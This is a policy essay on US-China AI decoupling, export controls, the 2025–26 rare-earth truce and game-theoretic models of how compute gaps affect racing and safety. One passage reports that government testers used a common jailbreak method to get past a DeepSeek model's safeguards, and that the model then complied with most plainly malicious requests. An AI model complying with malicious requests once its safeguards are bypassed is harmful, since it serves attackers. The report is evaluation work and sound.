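The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The ministry also cited safety, and the prohibited technologies include AI systems that write and modify malicious software. But wider restrictions may follow. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

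### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States has built a coalition called Pax Silica to keep allied suppliers on its side. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) describes it as an initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026).

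Building up reliable suppliers is de-risking. *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that the coalition could also serve containment, because its members control technologies that China needs and their cooperation influences China's access to them.

In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a related statement on AI opportunities, warning that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese AI camps. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Members of the American camp would share in AI investment opportunities but lose them if they joined China's competing initiative. Only Kazakhstan, an important source of critical minerals, belonged to both camps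 at the time.

China's initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in July. Xie and Huang report that its members would get easier access to Chinese technology under the new export rules. Both governments therefore use access to technology as a reward for joining their initiatives, which could widen a break between two countries into one between two blocs.

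The blocs are still loose. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, yet the November rule put it among the five countries whose chip purchases need extra licenses, because the United States feared smuggling.

### What suddenness changes

Suddenness matters because finding a substitute takes time. Suppose a factory has enough of a material to last *s* months and needs *t* months to find and test a replacement. If its supplier cuts it off without warning, it has to stop for

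t − s months

With *w* months of warning, it can begin looking for the replacement early and buy enough extra stock to last *e* months. The stoppage is then

t − s − w − e months

If a factory has three months' stock of a material and needs two years to find a replacement, a sudden cut-off leaves it without the material for 21 months. A year's warning and six extra months of stock would reduce that gap to three months. These figures are illustrative, but they show why four years of gradually tightening chip controls may have harmed China less than imposing the same controls overnight would have.

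A government that controls a chokepoint is also tempted to act first, because it loses leverage while its rival stockpiles and looks for substitutes. If officials expect a conflict, they may cut supplies before negotiations begin, and the other side may retaliate at once for the same reason. In a slower dispute, each government can threaten a measure, see how the other responds and withdraw the threat.

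Neither government needs a crisis to act quickly. American law lets BIS change export controls without prior notice or public comment, according to the H200 rule in the Federal Register. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, and the 60-day comment period came afterwards. Exporters of the 40 technologies had to register their deals, including those already under way, with China's Ministry of Commerce from the day it announced the draft. An American president who declares a national emergency can also block payments and property transfers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A crisis would mainly make these powers politically easier to use, since companies that normally lobby for exemptions would find it harder to defend sales to a likely enemy.

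Emergency measures can also last long after the emergency. When the main American export-control law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force under a declared national emergency until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Companies that have invested in substitutes have a reason to defend the restrictions that protect them, and officials don't want to be blamed for removing a control just before it is needed. Still, the H200 decision and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule show that an American government can loosen controls when business interests are strong and no war seems close.

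### The pandemic as a mild case

The COVID-19 pandemic was a mild test of premise 1 because neither country feared that it would lead to war between them. American goods trade with China fell from about $660 billion in 2018 to about $560 billion in 2019, before the pandemic, as the two governments imposed tariffs on each other. It stayed near $560 billion in 2020 and returned to about $660 billion in 2021.

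Shipments from China dropped when its factories closed in early 2020, but they recovered when the factories reopened and Americans staying at home bought more electronics and medical supplies. China had also promised to buy more American goods in a trade agreement signed in January 2020. Trade in 2021 was therefore much closer to its past trend than to the $505 billion that the Foretell forecasters had expected.

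Technology ties did suffer, mostly through deliberate policy. The United States had put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei with American technology, and that December it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to the list. China revised its own list of controlled technologies in August 2020 to cover recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of the video app TikTok to an American buyer. Travel, by contrast, nearly stopped because of the pandemic itself, and China's border restrictions lasted until January 2023.

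The pandemic may still have encouraged the technology restrictions by souring relations. But the campaign against Huawei began before the pandemic, and the largest step, the chip controls of October 2022, came after trade had recovered. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence for premise 1. It made the two countries more hostile, but neither cut most of its trade with the other as a result.

The break between Russia and the West in 2022 resembles crisis decoupling more closely. The United States restricted chip exports to Russia on the day of the invasion of Ukraine, and within a week Western governments had frozen much of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia later cut gas deliveries to Europe. But the United States had little to lose, because its goods trade with Russia was only about $36 billion in 2021, roughly a twentieth of its trade with China. The European Union, which had more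 at stake, banned chip exports quickly but went on buying Russian gas for years.

That difference suggests that governments in a crisis first cut what they can most easily do without. If so, the United States would stop selling chips to China before it stopped importing Chinese minerals. China would be more likely than the United States to stop the mineral trade.

### Whether interdependence prevents a full break

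Critics of premise 1 can point to how much trade has survived years of tariffs and controls. The American goods deficit with China was $15.2 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2026), so Americans imported at least that much from China that month. The monthly deficit averaged about $35 billion in 2018.

Much of the gap has moved to other countries. The July deficit was $27.5 billion with Mexico, $23.3 billion with Vietnam and $18.1 billion with Taiwan. Vietnam's figure was about seven times its monthly average in 2018. Some of the increase is probably goods with Chinese components, and some comes from factories that left China, but the deficit figures don't separate the two. If the share with Chinese components is large, a complete break would require the United States to police its trade with much of Asia and Latin America as well.

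Fear of retaliation is another restraint. Rhodium Group expects American policy to follow a "muddled path" between selling China more compute and fully enforcing the controls, partly because officials worry about how China would respond. The two governments also keep talking while they restrict each other. AsiaOne reported that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

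The best reply is that cutting off the supplies AI needs would not require stopping most trade. AI depends on a few inputs with very few suppliers. Besides ASML's lithography machines, these include silicon wafers for advanced electronics, about half of which come from two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO. Total trade could stay almost unchanged if these supplies stopped, so large trade figures do not refute premise 1 for AI.

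A sudden cut-off would probably block chipmaking machines more effectively than finished chips. ASML's machines are huge, few in number and dependent on the company's engineers. Finished chips are small and valuable, and a customer can use them from another continent. The United States took four years after its first broad chip controls to restrict overseas rentals, and Rhodium Group still regards smuggling as a gap that any coherent policy would have to close.

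The case for cutting off these inputs also depends on the kind of crisis. Fear of war would strengthen it because each side would expect to face the other's weapons. An economic collapse could weaken it. American chipmakers losing orders at home would press harder for permission to sell to China, and a government short of growth and tax revenue would have more reason to grant it. Premise 1 does not distinguish between the two kinds of crisis, but it is much more plausible for a military crisis than for a purely economic one.

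## Whether mutual dependence in supply chains restrains the race

Premise 2 applies an old idea to AI. Writers since the Enlightenment have argued that trade discourages war because each side would lose the goods and income that the other provides. Political scientists call this the commercial peace. The argument has four steps:

1. Two countries gain from trading with each other.
2. Each could punish a hostile act by stopping the trade.
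3. Each therefore gives up some hostile acts that it would otherwise find worthwhile.
4. If the trade ends for another reason, neither side can threaten to stop it, and those acts become worthwhile again.

Let G be what a government expects to gain from a hostile act, L the value of the trade it could lose, and p the chance that the rival responds by stopping that trade. The government holds back if

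p × L > G

Suppose the government's gain from going ahead (G) is 10, its possible loss (L) is 50, and the probability of that loss (p) is 0.4. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the gain, so the government holds back. If decoupling has already reduced L to 20, the expected loss is only 8, and the government goes ahead.

This reasoning applies to acts such as blacklisting companies, sabotage or a blockade, but much less to building AI. China does not stop buying American soybeans when an American company trains a larger model, so p is close to zero for most of the work in the race. Trade can restrain that work only where the work looks threatening enough to provoke a cut-off. Even if premise 2 is true, it implies more hostile measures, but not necessarily faster development.

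### 1914 and expected trade

The usual objection to the idea that trade restrains conflict is the First World War. In 1913 Britain was Germany's best export customer and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner, yet all three were at war a year later. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu reply that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose economic ties had weakened. Austria-Hungary had closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other buyers for its pork and bought its artillery from France, so Austria-Hungary lost much of its economic leverage over Serbia. Their argument explains how the war started better than it explains why Germany and Russia joined.

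Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than about the trade they have now. A dependent country that expects trade to stay open has a reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose its supplies may fight before it becomes weaker. On this account, German leaders before 1914 feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials. Japan in 1941 is a clearer case. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil but cut it off that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

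Copeland's idea changes how to calculate L. If trade is worth v a year, and each year there is a chance q that it will end whatever the government does, its expected total value is

L = v ÷ q

With v = 5 and q = 0.1, L is 50 and the government in the earlier example holds back. If a crisis raises q to 0.25, L falls to 20 and the government acts, even though nobody has cut trade yet. The restraint in premise 2 could therefore disappear as soon as both sides think decoupling is likely. A credible truce could restore it without any increase in trade.

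### Dependence as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a different objection in 2019, when they introduced the term "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with power over a hub can cut a rival off or monitor what passes through. For example, American law applies to advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories use American tools and software.

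On this view, dependence increases G as well as L, because cutting off a rival achieves more when the rival has no other supplier. Decoupling would leave each side with less to lose but also with fewer economic weapons, since a ban on chip sales achieves little against a country that makes its own. Economic attacks might become rarer after a complete break, but other hostile acts, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, would become more tempting because they would achieve as much as before and no longer put trade at risk.

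### The confrontation of 2025

In 2025 the United States and China used their chokepoints against each other on a larger scale than before. Trump announced tariffs on most countries on 2 April. Two days later the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in products such as the strong magnets in drones and missiles. By 12 April American tariffs on most Chinese goods stood at 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125 percent. The American government also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier export controls.

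China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so its export licensing soon caused shortages. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The two governments lowered their tariffs that month. In July the United States agreed to allow H20 chip sales to China again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of a deal over magnets.

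A second round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used for chips. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent.

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. It capped Trump's second-term tariffs at about 20 percent, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). The United States suspended its new ownership rule and China suspended its October controls, both for a year. China also paused a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 to retaliate for Biden's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi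 plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Mutual dependence did not stop either government from starting the confrontation, and tariffs reached levels close to an embargo within ten days. But it probably helped end the confrontation. The first round lasted about six weeks and the second about a month, and the American government made concessions on chips while its manufacturers were short of magnets. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping make the United States back down. But the April tariffs also alarmed the stock and bond markets, which would have put pressure on Trump even if magnets had been plentiful.

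The confrontation fits Farrell and Newman's account at least as well as it fits the theory that trade promotes peace. Each government used the other's dependence to harm it, and they bargained when both were hurt.

### The truce in 2026

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that the two sides had extended it to 10 January 2027, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Xi's visit to Washington at the time brought no progress on tariffs, rare earths or chip controls, according to MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026).

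On 16 November the American government announced its rule on renting compute to Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

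Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly, hour-long meeting, their third of the year after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, noted in The Straits Times' *The chip war’s next battleground* (2026) that the summit produced no further extension. The January date was unchanged as of 1 December, and the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

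China announced its own extensions in November. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) covers the tariffs and most of the mineral controls, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) covers the gallium ban.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
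| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 10 percent tariff on American goods | In force |

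The November chip rule tested the restraint because it was a hostile step taken during a truce. China could have retaliated without an announcement by letting the pause on the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, it extended the pause three days before the deadline. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further.

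This is roughly what Copeland's theory predicts of a government that expects trade to improve. The two countries were discussing mutual tariff cuts, and China had something to gain by waiting. But there are other possible explanations. Xi wanted calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Also, the day before China announced the extension, Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, after Trump called for his return. Huang had resigned little more than a week earlier (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

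The same events show that dependence did little to restrain the United States. Its officials complained on 6 November that rare-earth deliveries were still too small, and ten days later the government issued the chip rule anyway. Perhaps they judged, correctly so far, that China would not respond. The truce also does little for armed forces, because China never lifted its ban on dual-use exports to American military users. Military suppliers may still get Chinese materials through civilian companies, but there is less lawful trade left for a crisis to cut off in military supply, the area where premise 2 matters most.

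New tariffs could end the truce sooner than a dispute over chips would. American courts struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the administration wants to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. China has said it may adjust its own tariffs in response.

Both governments have used the truce to reduce the dependence that produced it. Bessent told a dinner in New York on 10 November that Americans had grown "too dependent on foreign supply" and presented less reliance on China as good for both countries (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). The Pax Silica coalition is also meant to reduce dependence. However, China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits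 Times. The United States is unlikely to replace that much supply before January 2027, or for some years afterwards.

### How a denied input becomes a national project

China's response to the chip controls shows how cutting off supply can end dependence. Before the controls, Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy domestic AI chips, because Nvidia's chips were faster and most developers already knew its software. Chinese chipmakers therefore lacked revenue and users to find the faults in their products.

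A ban gives domestic chipmakers customers who cannot buy the better foreign product. Sales pay for the next design, complaints from users lead to better software, and the government can justify subsidies on national security grounds. If the ban ends several years later, the domestic chips may be good enough to compete, and their makers will lobby against letting the foreign supplier back in.

AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the research company IDC for AI chips in Chinese data centres, which put Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent in the first half of 2026. Huang had a commercial interest in emphasising the loss, and the figures may define the market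 differently, but a fall this large is hard to explain without the controls.

China's goal of technological self-reliance predates the U.S. chip controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's Five-Year Plans had made it a national priority since the 13th plan, which began in 2016. Chinese companies nevertheless kept buying from Nvidia until the United States restricted sales. The controls seem to have led companies to act on the official goal by ordering domestic chips.

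### Efficient training and open models

Jin and colleagues also looked for changes in how Chinese developers work by counting "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project, usually made to modify it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project on the Chinese side and 0.012 on the American side. The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large, but it amounts to only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The gap was widest around the controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

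After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a small share of their parameters. Open release became more common too. In 2024 Alibaba published the weights of over 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 series, and Moonshot and Z.ai later moved from a mixed strategy towards open release.

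The comparison with American developers helps to rule out a worldwide surge of interest in AI as the explanation, but not causes that affected only China, such as OpenAI's decision to block access from there. Jin and colleagues present their results as an association. Both countries also had policies favouring open-source AI before the main controls.

If the controls did help persuade Chinese companies to publish their models, they increased one sign of an arms race, hostility, but reduced another, secrecy. American researchers use those models about as often as Chinese researchers do, so controls meant to separate the two countries may have created a new link between them. That link depends on both governments continuing to allow it.

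### What the controls cost

The controls still hurt Chinese AI developers, even as they adapted. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip built for the Chinese market to comply with the first American controls, so its success depended partly on American hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

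Domestic chips have not fully met Chinese companies' need for compute. Chinese suppliers held more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese companies probably would not rent so much compute abroad if they could get enough at home. When the United States restricted those rentals in November, Chinese AI stocks fell sharply.

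American companies also lost money because of the export controls. Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars of inventory because of the licensing requirement for its H20 chip. In a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo put the controls' cost to the global chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and warned that it would reduce research budgets for a decade.

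### Duplicating supply and speeding up the race

A country that builds what it used to import can spend far more on AI without moving any faster. Suppose a budget of 100 buys 100 units of compute from abroad. After a cut-off, the country spends 20 on new factories and pays 1.5 for each unit of domestic compute. The same budget now buys

(100 − 20) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 53 units

To get back to 100 units, the country would have to raise its budget by 70 percent, to 170, because of something its rival did. Measured by spending, the race would appear to have intensified, but the country would be training models no faster than before. The extra money and engineers would also be unavailable for other AI work.

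More efficient training, by contrast, can more than make up for what the country lost. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given model, 53 units do the work that about 107 did before. But if they publish the method, the rival can use it too, and may gain more in absolute terms because it has more chips.

The invented numbers leave out time. New factories produce little at first, but after some years they may supply cheap chips that no foreign government can block. Duplicated supply could therefore have its main effect on the speed of the race long after the cut-off, when the country no longer pays the extra cost or fears a ban. The United States would face a similar delay in replacing Chinese minerals. New refineries would not improve its models, but a secure supply of magnets would make it easier to mass-produce drones during a conflict.

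### Whether selling chips would keep China dependent

Huang and Triolo both want American companies to sell more to China. Huang argues that the United States benefits when developers everywhere, including in China, build on American technology, and he blames the controls for turning Nvidia's Chinese competitors into "giants". Lutnick made the case more bluntly in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

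Triolo is more concerned with conflict than with market share. In an essay for The Cairo Review, he argues that the controls have blocked cooperation on AI safety and could tempt either government to attack the other's data centres if its rival seemed close to AGI. He also doubts the controls' military value. He writes that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies and that no firm working for China's armed forces would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad. That may be true, but a model trained abroad on ordinary data could still be useful to an army.

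The opposing view is that the Chinese government will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells, so exports give China more compute now without giving the United States lasting influence. Rhodium Group's description of China's efforts to do without American chips and the timing of recent decisions both support this view. About two weeks after the United States agreed to resume H20 sales in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. AP reports that the Chinese government was already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips by the time Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

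The evidence favours each view for a different period. Before October 2022 the Chinese government wanted self-reliance, but Chinese companies bought almost all their AI chips from Nvidia, so continued sales might have preserved that dependence for years. By 2026 offering H200s could not restore it. Copeland's theory suggests this is because a Chinese company choosing a supplier has to consider whether sales will still be legal in three years, and the American government has restricted them, allowed them and restricted them again. American manufacturers have the same reason to doubt that Chinese magnets will remain available, even while the truce lasts.

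Selling chips may still slow the switch to domestic chips, because some companies will buy the better product while they can. But neither government can easily convince the other that supplies will continue through a crisis. If a crisis came in the early 2030s instead of 2027, each country would probably have more substitutes. A cut-off would then do less damage, and fear of a cut-off would restrain each country less.

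## Whether a wider gap in computing power slows or speeds the race

The strongest objection to the five-premise argument is that decoupling could end the close contest that makes the race dangerous. If China fell far behind in computing power, American developers could take more care without fear of losing, and Chinese developers might give up on a race they could not afford.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) supports the part of this case that concerns the leader. It argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic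 competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends.

The counterargument is that a trailing country facing permanent defeat has little reason to be careful. It could skip safety tests, steal its rival's models, sabotage data centres, threaten the chip factories in Taiwan, or put its effort into drones and other areas where it is stronger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that supporters of controls want.

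The leader might also use its advantage to go faster. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that combines export controls with domestic investment to widen the compute gap and reach AGI first. Planners who think the first country to build AGI will dominate for a century would be unlikely to use their lead to proceed more cautiously.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate its equations. Several teams compete to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

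score = capability − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety has no direct effect on the risk because the race ends when one team wins.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

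Let d be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way has an expected value of about s − d, while losing has an expected value of (1 − e) × s. The follower accepts defeat if

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − d

This simplifies to s ≤ d ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

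s = d ÷ e

as long as d is smaller than e. If the gap is at least as large as enmity, the leader can choose full safety (s = 1).

If e = 0.8 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5 percent. With a gap of 0.6, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. Once the gap reaches 0.8, the follower would have to take such large risks to win that it would prefer to lose.

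This supports the case for a wide gap, but only if enmity stays the same. Suppose a crisis doubles both the gap, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety stays at 0.5 because the two changes cancel out. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.4. Crisis decoupling would probably increase both the gap and enmity, and the model cannot show which would grow faster.

The equation also assumes that each team knows the other's capability, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that such knowledge can increase the risk.

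The gap in the equation is between the leader and the next team, whatever country that team is in. American companies hold the top positions, so pushing Chinese companies further back may leave d unchanged. It could still help by removing competitors. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is

1 − 1 ÷ (number of teams + 1)

That is 83 percent with five teams and 67 percent with two. American companies may also fear each other's victory less than China's, which would reduce e. But the United States would get the full benefit of a wide national gap only if its own companies stopped racing each other.

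### Who cuts corners

In the Armstrong model, the follower is less careful than the leader. With a gap of 0.6 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.75 and the follower 0.15. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models the same problem with states racing to deploy a risky technology. In that model, the state that is behind has the stronger incentive to cut corners, because it would probably lose a careful race.

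Anthropic's evidence on Chinese laboratories fits this pattern. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that when testers used a common method to get around its safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings do not show that being behind caused the neglect, because Chinese laboratories also have less money and work under different rules.

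### The 2026 model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled whether two states would agree to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which brings a 15 percent risk if that state wins. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, d, which combines computing power, research progress and national income
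- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of a catastrophe, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which gives the follower a chance of winning by luck

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ σ))

Roussel and colleagues then derive the cost of catastrophe at which each state would rather pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two conditions that matter most are approximately:

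- The leader pauses even if the follower races when C ≥ 19.7 × (1 − P) − 1.
- The follower pauses if the leader does when C ≥ 5.2 × P − 1.

As the gap widens, P rises, so the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The table shows the model's results for three gap sizes and three severities of catastrophe.

| Gap (d) | Leader's chance of winning (P) | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 5 |
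|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| 0.5 | 99% | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" and the case in which only the follower races "Subversion".

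The follower races in that case because it has little to lose. It would almost certainly lose a careful race, and its racing is dangerous only if it wins. For the same reason, catastrophe is less likely when only the follower races. The chance is about 6 percent at a gap of 0.2 and 0.4 percent at a gap of 0.5, compared with 15 percent when both states race. A wide gap can therefore make the world safer in this model even though the follower keeps racing.

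The two models reach different conclusions about the follower because they treat risk differently. Armstrong's follower has to give up more safety to overcome a larger gap, so a large enough gap makes winning too dangerous to be worthwhile. In the 2026 model, racing always carries the same 15 percent risk, and luck can overcome any gap. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that losing to a rival is never worse than a disaster, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than a safe win is good. A government that believes a catastrophe would be that bad may pause even when it is behind.

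Both models leave out the most important ways the follower could respond. The gap is fixed, so the follower can't steal a model or bomb a data centre to close it. The race also ends when one side wins, although in reality a losing state could go on to build its own system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that governments would make a series of choices over time instead of a single one.

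### How wide the compute gap could become

On 2 December 2026 Rhodium Group published projections of the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States divided by the total compute available to Chinese firms. Under a lenient policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under a strict policy, the United States would stop smuggling and unregulated rentals and withdraw the licences for H200 exports.

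| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times, instead of 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Under the strict policy, the size of the gap depends heavily on how quickly China's chip production grows, because Chinese companies are left dependent on domestic chips. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case. Under the strict policy, Chinese companies have about 6 units if domestic production grows slowly and 20 if it grows quickly. Under the lenient policy, they have 20 and 33, respectively. Faster growth adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, but this more than triples the Chinese total under the strict policy and raises it by only about two-thirds under the lenient one.

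Strict controls could also raise Chinese chip production, as earlier controls seem to have done, which would make the 17-fold gap less likely. Anthropic doubts this effect is large, because China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before the controls and still cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity.

The gap is 5 under both policies, but a crisis would affect them differently. China would keep all 20 units if it had reached that level with its own chips. If it had relied on American help, it might have only about 6 units of its own, and a crisis that removed everything else would widen the gap from 5 to about 17. The actual increase would be smaller because imported chips already in China would keep working. Still, a lenient policy could leave China more exposed to a sudden cut-off, the kind of shock most likely to frighten its government.

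Several other published figures measure something different:

- Production: the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.
- Performance per chip: David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It is a coincidence that this matches Rhodium Group's 17.
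- Access to Nvidia chips: Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that looser American rules would cut the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The gap in chip production is much wider than the gap in available compute because Chinese companies also use foreign chips, some of them illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Enforcement could therefore change the gap in available compute considerably, but it would only affect future shipments.

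### Whether compute gaps have produced gaps between models

The American lead in computing power has so far not produced a lead of similar size in AI research or models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one but the lead in research at only a few months. In August 2026 Rhodium Group judged the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but level with China in AI models.

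In July 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap in AI capability to widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly held China back. By November 2026, however, the best Chinese open-weight models had moved closer to the frontier at release, so the gap had not widened among publicly released models.

Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship held for larger gaps, doubling the compute gap from 6 times to 12 times would raise the speed advantage only from about 2.5 times to 3.6 times. Laboratories also use much of their compute to serve customers, which does not improve the next model.

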